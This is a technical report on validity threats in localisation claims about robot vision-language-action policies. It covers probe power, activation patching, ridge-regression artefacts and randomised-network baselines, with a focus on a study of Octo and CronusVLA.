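# Threats to Validity in Claims About Where Robot Policies Process Information

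## How robot policies work and what it means to locate a computation

A robot policy is a function that takes what a robot senses and returns what the robot should do next. In classical robotics, engineers write this function from explicit models of the arm, its motors and its surroundings. Many current policies are instead neural networks that learn the function from recorded demonstrations. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output robot movements.

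A VLA learns the steps from image to movement during training, so no engineer designs them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to recover those steps. Many of their findings are localisation claims, which state that a policy holds some named information, or uses it for the action, at particular layers or components. For example, a claim might be that the cup's position is available from layer 2 onward and no longer affects the movement after layer 8. Sceptics have four standard objections: the measuring instrument was too weak, the effect was random variation in the robot's output, another method would have pointed to a different layer, or the researchers looked at too few kinds of policy. How much each objection matters depends on how the policy produces its output and how the researchers measured it.

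### From image and instruction to movement

*Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a template that almost every current VLA follows. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token, which here is a list of numbers. One image yields a few hundred tokens. The instruction is also turned into tokens, each standing for a word or part of a word. All the tokens enter the backbone, a large network already trained on image-text pairs from the web. In typical open models, the backbone has 2 to 7 billion parameters. An action head then turns the backbone's output into movements.

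The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer, an attention step lets each token take in information from other tokens, and another step processes each token separately. The layer adds the result to the numbers it received and passes the sum to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. By layer 5, for example, the token for the patch that shows the cup's handle may also carry information about the word "cup", which attention has moved there. Because information moves between tokens as well as up through the layers, a precise localisation claim has to name both the layer and the tokens.

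The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy predicts at once. *$\pi_0$* (2024) describes a policy of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy takes two or three images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns a chunk of 50 actions. Its backbone has 3 billion parameters, and its action head, a smaller transformer called an action expert, has 300 million. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) presents a successor with a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million.

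Designers commonly connect an action expert to the backbone in one of two ways, and the choice changes what a layer number means. In $\pi_0$, the expert has as many layers as the backbone, and at each layer its tokens attend to the backbone's tokens at the same depth. Every backbone layer therefore has a direct path to the action. In other designs, the expert takes its input from one chosen point in the backbone. The humanoid-robot policy GR00T N1 uses features from a middle layer, according to *Physical AI*. Anything the backbone computes above that layer cannot affect the robot's movement, so a finding that information stops mattering there would reflect the architecture rather than anything the policy learned.

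The term VLA has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, the policy's backbone must come from a pretrained vision-language model. Octo, a policy of at most 93 million parameters, does not meet this definition, and *$\pi_0$* states that Octo is not a VLA. This report uses the wide sense from here on, which covers any policy that maps images and an instruction to movements. The difference matters when someone generalises from Octo to "VLAs", because most readers will picture a model some thirty times larger.

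### Action heads, and why some of them start from noise

The oldest approach divides the fixed range of each action dimension, such as the gripper's sideways motion, into 256 bins. The backbone then predicts a bin number just as a language model predicts the next word. On a range from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and no movement can be more precise than that. A chunk of 50 steps for an arm with seven action dimensions would take 350 tokens, generated one after another. The FAST tokenizer shortens the sequence by first compressing the whole chunk, much as image formats discard fine detail. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a study of continued pre-training for VLAs, uses FAST as one of four representative families of action head. The others are direct regression and two versions of flow matching that differ in how they attach to the backbone.

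A regression head outputs the numbers of the chunk directly, in a single pass. It can fail when more than one movement would be right. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) points out that regression heads tend to learn the mean of such alternatives. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path runs into the obstacle. Training on absolute errors replaces the mean with the median, but the head still outputs a single movement and cannot represent both alternatives.

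Diffusion and flow-matching heads get round this with an additional input that changes from run to run: random noise. A function of the image alone can return only one chunk per image. Once the noise varies, the same image can lead to the left-hand path on one run and the right-hand path on the next, in about the proportions found in the demonstrations. The head starts from a chunk $\mathbf{A}^0$ that consists entirely of random numbers from a normal distribution and refines it in small steps. For flow matching the step is

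$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\, \mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}).$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ stands for the images, the instruction and the joint angles, $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished chunk), $\delta$ is the step size, and $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ is the direction the network computes. In training, the network receives a blend of a recorded chunk and random noise and learns to predict the chunk minus the noise, which is the straight-line direction from the noise to the chunk. $\pi_0$ takes ten steps of $\delta = 0.1$.

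Suppose the head outputs a single number instead of a chunk, the only correct movement is 0.5, and the random start is −0.3. The ideal direction is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, so each of ten steps adds 0.08 and the last arrives at 0.5. A start of 1.2 gives a direction of −0.7 and also arrives at 0.5. If both −1 and +1 were correct, the start would determine which one the head produced. Diffusion heads also remove noise step by step, generally in more steps. Real networks only approximate the ideal direction, so even when one movement is clearly right, two runs on the same image end in slightly different places unless the researcher fixes the noise. Regression heads, and bin-predicting heads that always take the most probable token, do not vary in this way.

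### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. Say there are 1,000 recorded camera frames, and for each one the distance between gripper and cup is on file. The researcher runs the policy on all of them, stores the activations $z$ at layer 4, and uses 800 frames to find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w^\top z + b$ comes close to the distance. The other 200 frames are the test. If the distances there have a variance of 100 cm² and the probe's mean squared error is 25 cm², then

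$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{25}{100} = 0.75,$$

and the probe predicts three quarters of the variance. Guessing the average distance every time would score about 0. An error of 120 cm² would give −0.2, worse than guessing.

Linear probes can recover much more from some policies than from others. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues recovered action-relevant features accurately from $\pi_{0.5}$, a later version of $\pi_0$, but poorly from OpenVLA, which predicts discrete action tokens.

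Unlike probing, which only reads a network's activations, activation patching changes them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. It is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. The method takes three passes through the network, which *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates with a language model and two landmarks. For a robot, the first pass, called the donor run, could use an image with the cup on the right, for which the policy predicts a sideways movement of +4 cm. In the second pass, the cup is on the left and the prediction is −4 cm. The third pass repeats the second, except that the researcher replaces the activations of the image tokens at layer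 3 with those from the donor run. If the prediction is now +3 cm, it has moved 7 of the 8 cm between the first two predictions, so replacing those activations was enough to reproduce most of the effect of the cup's position on the action.

The researcher then repeats the third pass at layer 10, and the prediction stays at −4 cm. The image tokens at layer 10 may still hold the cup's position, and a probe may read it from them accurately. But the action no longer depends on the position held in those tokens, perhaps because other tokens received the position in earlier layers. This dependence ends somewhere between layers 3 and 10, and the researcher can narrow down where by patching each layer in turn.

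A language model's answer is easy to reduce to one number, such as the score of the word "Paris". An action chunk contains hundreds of numbers, so the researcher must choose how to summarise them. A common choice is the distance between the patched and unpatched actions, which measures how much the action changed but not whether it moved towards the donor's action.

### Present in the network, used for the action

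A policy that sorts cups may well carry the colour of the tablecloth through all its layers, because the colour is in the image and nothing in training removes it. A probe would find the colour, even though the arm would move the same way over any tablecloth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why good probe accuracy does not show that a network uses what the probe found: later layers may never draw on the information, and the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the target in the data.

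Showing that a policy uses the information it contains therefore takes an intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) first found directions inside $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA that correspond to ordinary concepts, and noted that this did not prove a causal link to the robot's behaviour. They then forced OpenVLA's neurons for "fast" or "slow" to fixed values while a simulated robot worked through ten tasks. The "fast" neurons produced movements about 28 percent larger on average than the "slow" ones. Researchers can also intervene on the input. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports on a policy that receives video of its own past and keeps count of completed steps. Masking one completed pick-and-place event in the video lowered the count by exactly one, which is hard to explain unless the policy uses that stretch of video.

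### The parts of a localisation claim

A full localisation claim has three parts: which layers contain the information, up to which layer it affects the action, and which class of policies this holds for. Liao and Cao (2026) make such a claim in *Present but Not Remembered* about the previous camera frame, which some policies receive along with the current one. They report that the previous frame's content can be decoded at nearly every layer of Octo's smaller version, that the action stops depending on it halfway up the network, and that a policy with a different architecture uses it under different circumstances.

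People who want to use a claim usually need only some of its parts. In *Progress Probes*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate task progress from $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations, and raised an alarm when the estimate fell behind schedule. The alarm told failing from successful runs with a score of about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such an alarm only requires that the information be present in the activations, whether or not the policy uses it. An engineer who wants to correct a robot's behaviour by changing its activations needs the second part, the effect on the action. When Häon and colleagues activated neurons for "up" only in OpenVLA's late layers, the gripper moved about twelve times as far on average as when they activated such neurons only in the early layers, although the results varied so widely that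 the effect was modest in statistical terms. Someone adding a memory module also needs to know the cutoff. Liao and Cao advise feeding new information in before the cutoff, and if they had placed it too late in the network, an engineer who followed their advice could build a module with no influence on the robot.

Barez and colleagues stress that even a correct claim about where a network processes information leaves open how the network computes it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that single layers are too coarse a unit to divide a network cleanly.

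The four objections apply to different parts of the claim. The weak-probe objection concerns whether the information is present. When a probe finds nothing, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form the probe cannot extract. Random noise in the output threatens the claim that the information affects the action. If patching shifts the predicted gripper position by 3 mm, and two unpatched runs on the same image already differ by 3 mm, the shift is not evidence that the patch had an effect. Dependence on method threatens the claim about the cutoff. If replacing activations gave a different layer from attention knockout, which blocks chosen tokens from attending to others, the reported layer would partly depend on the technique. Testing too few architectures weakens claims about a class of policies, because two policies that behave differently usually differ in training data and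 size as well as in design.

Each of these objections is a threat to validity because it offers a rival explanation of the same result. A limitation of scope leaves the result intact but restricts where it applies. A garden thermometer hanging in full sun gives the wrong temperature for the garden. Moving it into the shade corrects the reading, but only for the garden, not for the next town.

Whether a limitation threatens a claim's validity or is only a matter of scope depends on how the claim is worded. The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing is an example. In open-loop testing, researchers feed recorded images to the policy and read the predicted action, which no robot carries out. In closed-loop testing, the robot acts, the cameras record the outcome, and the policy responds to it. Liao and Cao tested open-loop because patching one layer after another requires an input that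 stays the same. In their appendix on threats to validity, they discuss the four objections and add this choice as a fifth, which they class as a matter of scope. They are right for a claim about predicted actions. If they had claimed that a robot would complete its tasks equally well without the previous frame, open-loop testing would have threatened that claim's validity, because small differences in prediction can lead a moving robot into situations that no recording contains. The same reasoning applies to the number of architectures tested. Two policies are enough to show that policies differ, but far too few to show that architecture is the reason.

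## When a probe finds nothing: information absent or probe too weak

One of Liao and Cao's main findings is that their probes recovered a fair amount about the previous camera frame from Octo's activations, but almost nothing that the current frame does not also show. They conclude that the history inside the policy duplicates the present, and they advise designers of memory modules to add information that only the past contains. That advice would be unfounded if the activations already contain such information and the probes were too weak to detect it.

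The finding rests on two scores. $A_1$ is the R² of a probe that predicts the previous frame from that frame's own tokens, called history tokens. For $A_4$, Liao and Cao predict the previous frame from the current frame's activations, subtract this prediction, and probe the history tokens for the remainder. In the smaller version of Octo, $A_1$ reached 0.389, while $A_4$ never exceeded 0.019.

### What power means for a probe

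Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. For a probe, the test is the whole procedure of collecting frames, fitting the weights, scoring them on held-out frames and comparing the score with chance. The same procedure might have a power of 0.95 for information that accounts for 30 percent of a target's variance but 0.10 for information that accounts for 2 percent, so saying that a probe had enough power is meaningful only for a stated effect size.

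A score near zero can mean that the information is absent, that the probe had too few examples to find good weights, or that the probe has the wrong form, so that no choice of weights would extract the information. For instance, a linear probe cannot compute whether two activations have the same sign, no matter how many examples it is trained on. More examples fix a shortage of data, while a probe of the wrong form must be replaced with one of a different form, and neither change helps if the information is absent.

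### How many examples a probe needs

Suppose a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression, with no penalty on large weights, to $n$ examples with $p$ normally distributed features. Let $R^2_{\text{true}}$ be the share of variance that the best possible linear probe would predict. The score to expect on new data is then about

$$R^2_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{true}})\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

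The fraction $p/(n-p-1)$ reflects the error added by estimating $p$ weights from noisy data. Liao and Cao used 200 frame pairs and five-fold cross-validation, so each of the five fits used 160 pairs for training and the other 40 for testing. With 50 features the fraction is 50/109, or 0.46, and the measured R² is expected to be zero or less if the true R² is below about 0.31. If the true R² were 0.02, the same probe would need more than 2,500 training examples before the expected measurement rose above zero.

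Liao and Cao used ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps weights small unless the data strongly support large ones. A heavily penalised probe predicts something close to the average every time, so it scores near zero instead of far below it. The table compares the two methods for 160 examples and 50 features, using figures calculated for illustration rather than taken from a study. The ridge column uses a standard large-sample formula and assumes ideal conditions, with uncorrelated features of equal variance, a signal spread evenly over them, and the best possible penalty.

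| True R² | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.001 |

Ridge regression removes the large negative scores, but a weak signal still scores close to zero. Under these assumptions, a true R² of 0.10 would produce roughly the score that Liao and Cao report as their ceiling for $A_4$.

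Real activations are far from these ideal conditions because a few directions usually account for most of the variance. Along a direction where the training activations have a sum of squares $d$, ridge keeps a fraction $d/(d+\alpha)$ of the fitted weight. With $\alpha = 100$, a direction with $d = 10{,}000$ keeps 99 percent and one with $d = 10$ keeps 9 percent. The probe can therefore miss nearly all the information in low-variance directions even when it does well on information in high-variance ones.

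Small samples have produced misleading nulls. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for linear probes of molecular geometry at sample sizes from 50 to 2,000. With 50 samples, all the models trained to predict energies gave a negative R², while two other models scored above 0.13. The models' ranking at that size nearly matched the final ranking, so 50 samples were enough to compare models but not to decide whether any one of them contained the information.

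Researchers can estimate power before drawing a conclusion. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for comparing two probes that classify the same test items. It uses McNemar's test, which ignores the items that both probes get right or both get wrong. If only probe A is right on 30 items and only probe B on 18, the statistic is $(30-18)^2/(30+18) = 3.0$, short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Twice as much data with the same proportions gives 6.0, which is significant. To estimate power, Zhu and colleagues used an earlier simulation method. They drew many samples from the test data, ran the test on each, and counted the share that came out significant. By convention, they required a share of at least 0.8.

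The sample sizes Zhu and colleagues needed varied widely with the size of the difference. In one test, they added random noise to word vectors and checked whether a probe for verb tense could tell the noisy vectors from the clean ones. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test items gave a power of 0.8. With a variance of 0.03, the comparison needed up to 16,384. Some comparisons never became significant. On a task about swapped words, they found no significant difference between a linear probe and a small neural network even with about 16,400 test items. They treat such a comparison as "collapsed", meaning that there is no difference for more data to reveal. Their procedure handles classification, but the same simulation works for R² if the researcher resamples whole recordings.

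Newer work adds a factor that matters for robot video: how many of the examples carry the information at all. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that look for demographic information in language models when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences mentions it (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the ridge penalty). They derive the number of test examples needed as

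$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\,\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations and the two $z$ values depend on the significance level and the desired power. For a 5 percent level and a power of 0.8 they add up to 2.49. With $s = 1$ and one informative sentence in ten, the budget is about 2,600 examples, and with one in twenty it is four times that. However far apart the groups are, 300 examples require 5 to 6 percent of them to be informative. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as underpowered.

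Most consecutive robot frames look alike, so the earlier frame rarely contains information missing from the later one. Liao and Cao searched their 250 frame pairs for objects that had disappeared or gone dark and found three cases (1.2 percent) at the loosest setting. A probe has little chance of learning what a vanished object looks like from three examples, although Hai and Li's formula is for two-way classification and does not transfer exactly to R². Arm movement is more common and is a more likely source of information unique to the previous frame.

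### A probe of the wrong form

Critics mention linearity more than any other restriction on probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, a linear probe scored only 0.560 on one quantity and a small neural network scored 0.525, so linearity was not the reason for the low score.

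A nonlinear probe has more to learn than a linear one, so it needs more data. Hai and Li compared the two types in 72 settings with 300 examples each, and the linear probe was usually better. It made 69 detections, compared with 53 for a small neural network and 46 for a kernel method. If someone reran the Octo analysis with a neural network on the same 200 frame pairs and again found nothing, the second null result would add little to the first.

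For images, pooling can matter more than linearity. Pooling reduces an image's tokens to one list of numbers, usually by taking the mean or maximum of each activation across tokens, and it tends to lose where things are. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) avoided pooling when they probed a VLA for depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Their nonlinear probe takes all the visual tokens in their places and outputs a depth map. They ran the same probe on the vision-language model from which the VLA was made. At the last layer, the probe put 75 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the reference depth in the original model and 51 percent in the VLA. The original model is a good positive control, a test on information known to be there, because it has the same architecture and received the same frames.

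The VLA had not lost the difference for good, despite its lower score. When Hackett and colleagues deleted what the token-by-token processing steps of the last three layers add to the activations and trained a fresh probe, the score rose from 51 to 58 percent. Deletion cannot supply new depth information, so those layers had been covering up information that earlier layers still held. The result comes from a single training run per probe, though the same deletion in the original model changed little.

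A low probe score is easily taken as a fact about the model. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) fitted linear probes to mean-pooled activations from seven VLAs, using 200 objects from one dataset and 88 from another. From the tokens that name the object, the probes ranked objects by mass 19 percentage points better than chance, and Xu concludes that VLAs encode physical properties weakly. The probes did better on price (30 points) and on whether an object typically makes a sound (31 points). The comparison is fair because all three tasks were rankings with a chance level of 50 percent and used the same objects and probes, so mass does seem harder to read out than price. But these scores are not enough to show that mass is weakly encoded. A fifth of the objects were held out, which left 40 in the larger test set, and a probe that kept the tokens separate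 or had more objects to learn from might have scored much higher on every property.

### The argument from 81 settings

Liao and Cao argue in their appendix that their probe was not underpowered. They chose 81 probe settings to make $A_4$ as large as possible, but the largest value was only 0.019, while the same probe reached 0.389 on $A_1$.

The 81 probe settings vary the layer, pooling, target and ridge penalty, but all are linear, pool the history tokens, and use the same small stimulus set. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that when every attempted probe fails, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. That seems right when the probes have different weaknesses. These 81 share the most important ones, so their failures are little stronger as evidence than a few failures would be.

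The value of 0.019 is, if anything, too high an estimate of what these probes can recover, because the best of 81 noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. This strengthens Liao and Cao's case on the narrow point that pooled linear probes recover very little.

The score of 0.019 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. In a preliminary run, a probe on the current frame's tokens had an R² of 0.374 at layer 4. If Liao and Cao subtracted a prediction of about this quality to obtain the target for $A_4$, about 63 percent of the previous frame's variance remained in the target. Most of that remainder would be ordinary background, visible in both frames, that a pooled linear probe cannot read from either. Suppose that real change between the frames makes up 5 percent of the previous frame's variance. A probe that captured all of the change and none of the background would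 then score 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08. The observed 0.019 would be about a quarter of that maximum, which is not negligible. The 5 percent is invented, and the real figure could be smaller or larger, but Liao and Cao could have measured it.

The positive control has a similar weakness. Calling it "the same probe" is slightly generous, because the eight settings with the highest $A_4$ all use a penalty of 100 and none of them has an $A_1$ above 0.250, whereas the 0.389 comes from a penalty of 10. An $A_1$ of 0.25 would still be a clear success. The larger problem is that the target for $A_1$ is a reduced colour version of the whole previous frame, in which tables, walls and lighting account for most of the variance. These differ a great deal from scene to scene and probably dominate the activations, and ridge regression works best on dominant features. Only the previous frame can show that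 the gripper was two centimetres further left, or that a spoon was visible before the arm covered it. Success on $A_1$ doesn't show that the probe can detect such small details. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, respected this limit when probing a language model for the path it had not chosen in a small symbolic maze. In a follow-up experiment, the positive controls passed and the probe still scored 0.521, where 0.5 is chance, but Sion did not conclude that the model held no such information.

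### What the history tokens can contain

In Liao and Cao's results, the probe found almost nothing at layer 0, the input to the first transformer layer, although the information was there. The probe's R² for the previous frame was 0.022 at layer 0, 0.278 one layer later, and 0.398 at layer 4.

The first number must understate what the history tokens contain at layer 0. Octo (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) passes each image through a few convolution layers, cuts the result into patches and adds learned numbers to each patch to mark its position. These are the tokens at layer 0. After that, a frame's tokens can attend only to the instruction and to tokens from the same or an earlier time step, so the previous frame's tokens never receive anything from the current frame. Whatever the probe read at layer 4 therefore came from the previous frame's own tokens at layer 0, apart from anything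 the instruction gives away about the scene. Those layer-0 tokens held at least the information behind the 0.398, and the probe recovered about a twentieth of it.

Pooling is probably why the probe finds nothing at layer 0. Position embeddings are only added to the patch embeddings there, so the mean over all 256 patches is the same whether a red patch sits in the top left corner or the bottom right. Taking the maximum helps only a little. In later layers, attention and token-by-token processing mix content with position, so the pooled values begin to reflect the layout of the scene. In Liao and Cao's patching experiments, replacing the history tokens at layer 0 changed the action more than replacing them at any later layer tested, which also suggests that layer 0 contains information.

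This proves that a pooled linear probe on these tokens can score 0.02 even when the information is plentiful, but not that the probe also fails at layers 2 to 6, where the best $A_4$ scores come from and where it reads the static scene.

Octo's attention rule gives its history tokens no access to the current frame, so Liao and Cao's description of such policies as storing "a copy of the present labeled as the past" does not fit Octo. Its history tokens hold the previous frame, which resembles the current one because the two were taken moments apart. The redundancy is therefore in the video, at least at first, and it is unclear whether later layers keep or discard the small part that differs. Ghosh and colleagues mention that in preliminary experiments the gains from history diminished sharply beyond the first additional frame. This suggests that the first additional frame was of some use,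 which it could not have been if it had exactly duplicated the current one.

Liao and Cao's central claim, that the action stops depending on the history tokens by layer 6, rests on activation patching, which gives the same result whatever the tokens contain and however badly a probe reads them. The weak-probe objection therefore does not undermine the cutoff, but it still applies to their explanation for it, that there is "almost nothing unique to deploy". A policy could carry unique information about the past through every layer and ignore it, and the patching results would look the same. If the information is missing, a designer has to supply it from outside, whereas if it is there but unused, further training might be enough to make the policy use it.

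### A broken probe and its repair

Liao and Cao caught one false null, in CronusVLA, the second policy they studied. CronusVLA condenses each past frame into a list of 896 numbers. Their first probe on these numbers had an R² of −0.004, which on its own would suggest that the policy retains no information about the previous frame.

They also ran the probe on shuffled labels, pairing each frame's activations with the content of some other frame. This control is usually a check against a probe that succeeds too easily, and a score near zero passes it. The shuffled score was −0.463. A probe with nothing to learn should predict roughly the average and score about zero, so this one must have fitted large weights to chance patterns in the training data. Its score nearly matches the −0.46 expected in the earlier example with 160 examples, 50 features, no penalty and a true R² of zero, which suggests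 that the ridge penalty had almost no effect. The real labels scored far better than the shuffled ones under the same overfitting, so there had to be some signal.

The cause was the scale of the features. A given ridge penalty has little effect when the activations are large, because small weights can then produce large predictions. Liao and Cao rescaled each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one and tried penalties from 100 to 100,000. As a cross-check, they reduced the 896 features to the 50 directions with the most variance. The shuffled score rose to −0.032, and $A_1$ was 0.142 in both versions. $A_4$ was −0.011.

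The repair is convincing for $A_1$. For $A_4$ it has the same limits as in Octo, because a probe that no longer overfits may still fail to detect a small signal. A shuffled score near zero shows that the probe does not detect information that isn't there, but it doesn't measure how much real information the probe misses.

### Checks that separate absence from weakness

The easiest check is to run the probe where the information is certain to be present. For $A_4$, a researcher can replace the history activations with the pixels of the previous frame and keep the same target, 200 pairs and choice of penalties. The target was computed from those pixels, so a low score can only come from the probe or the sample size. A score of 0.6 on pixels and 0.02 on activations would be good evidence that Octo discards the difference between frames. A score of 0.03 on pixels would mean that the 81 settings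 had not tested whether the activations contain that difference. Sion found a failure of this kind after the first maze experiment, in which the probe identified the unchosen path in 2.0 percent of cases, about the rate of guessing. Later diagnostics showed that, from one of its inputs, the probe could not recover even some of the labels printed in the prompt.

A planted signal tests the probe further, because the researcher controls the signal's size. One could paste a small coloured square at a random place in the previous frame only, run Octo, and probe the history tokens for the square's position. Repeating this with fainter and smaller squares shows when the probe starts to miss them. The researcher has to add the signal before pooling, because pooling is the step most suspected of hiding information. Averaging 256 tokens shrinks a change in one of them to 1/256 of its size, and a signal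 added afterward would not be tested against that loss.

Several recent studies of other networks use this method. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, injected a known signal at graded strengths, reran the whole analysis each time, and made no claim about signals below the detection limit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a language model lacks an unusual kind of curvature, but only after its estimator had returned 4.00 for a planted case with a true value of 4. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) gives the strength at which a planted signal is found 80 percent of the time, but notes that its units are artificial and do not correspond to those of real brain recordings. Similarly, detecting the coloured square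 when it is bright does not establish that the probe would detect a gripper that moved two centimetres, so the faintest squares should be about as conspicuous as the real changes.

A different type of probe is worth trying once there is enough data to fit it, and Octo's tokens can provide that data. A researcher can skip pooling and fit one small probe, with the same weights for all patches, that predicts each patch's colour from that patch's own token. The 160 training frames then yield 40,960 examples for 384 features. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the effective number of examples is much lower, but it should still be well above 160, which makes a nonlinear probe feasible. The method assumes that a token in a middle layer still mainly describes its own patch, and the researcher can test this on the static scene.

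A null result needs a confidence interval and the smallest effect the probe could have detected. Liao and Cao give $A_4$ only as a point estimate. By the usual approximation, an R² near 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.02 for a single target quantity and 200 examples. Averaging over many pixels reduces this error, while using frames from the same recording increases it. The safest course is therefore to keep each recording entirely in the training or the test set, as Hackett and colleagues did, and to resample whole recordings to compute the interval. Cross-validation also adds some variation. Hai and Li measured chance scores that varied 20 to 31 percent more than the textbook formula predicts.

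If scores on shuffled labels have a standard deviation of 0.02, a result must exceed about 0.033 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the true score must be about 0.05 for the test to detect it four times out of five. With those figures, Liao and Cao could report that pooled linear probes did not detect $A_4$, but would probably have done so if it were 0.05 or more. Whether 0.05 is small depends on the same probe's score on the raw pixels.

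## When a probe finds something: chance, correlated context and unused information

A high probe score can also be misleading, and more data or a stronger probe will not prevent that. Suppose a linear probe predicts from a policy's activations how far a drawer is open, with an R² of 0.9 on new frames. The score may come from the fitting procedure, in which case the probe would do about as well on an untrained network. The probe may instead rely on the position of the arm, which moves with the drawer as it pulls it. Or the probe may correctly detect how far the drawer is open, but the policy may not use that information when it chooses a movement. Baselines can reveal the first problem and images in which the drawer and arm move independently can reveal the second, but only an intervention on the activations can reveal the third.

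### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs' emotional content, because the researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for a similar error, in which a complete analysis of a neural network still returns an explanation even though the network cannot contain the relevant mechanism.

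The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Some directions in the activations correlated with the sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe beat chance. The correlations are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the probe probably succeeded for a different reason. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the average depends on whether the sentence contains "awful" or "wonderful", and the probe can learn for itself which words are favourable.

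*Dead Salmons* separates four ways in which such findings go wrong:

- Estimation error comes from limited data, random seeds and uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, researchers report a readable concept as evidence that the network computes it.

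The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$. If none of 20 copies reaches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them do, $\hat p$ is 3/21, or 0.14.

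With 100 copies, this test changed the outcome of three probing experiments. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the input word embeddings already reached an R² of about 0.45, and still reached about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained layers did better, by a clear margin near the end of the network.

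If a probe does worse on the trained network than on a random copy, training did not make the information easier to read at that layer, though the information may still be present. This undermines any claim that the network has learned to represent the information there. The concern is serious for VLAs because they take images as input, and even a random network preserves much of what an image shows. Liao and Cao checked $A_1$ against shuffled labels but report no comparison with a randomised network, so Octo's training may have contributed little to the 0.389.

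The choice of randomisation matters too. *Dead Salmons* lists alternatives that take less compute than randomising all the weights, including a random rotation of the activations at the layer under study. The rotation is useless for a ridge probe, because refitting the probe undoes it and gives exactly the same score. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, describes another check that cannot fail. At the last text position, the input to the first layer is the same token in every example, so a probe there scores exactly 0.500 whatever the quality of the experiment. The more useful baseline in that study was a probe on the brightness, contrast and motion of the video, which scored between 0.58 and 0.66 without using a video-language model.

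### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the activations and the target, so the probe should score at chance on held-out data. If it does not, something is wrong with the procedure. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how far scores can differ from chance by luck, provided the researcher repeats every step each time, including choosing the best layer and penalty.

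Passing a random-label check reveals little about which information a successful probe uses. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a probe on vision-language models separated real images from noise images with an accuracy of at least 0.99. With random labels, its accuracy averaged about 0.48, which suggests that the probe had detected a real difference between the two kinds of image. But real images and noise differ in many ways, and the random labels do not narrow down which of these differences the probe used.

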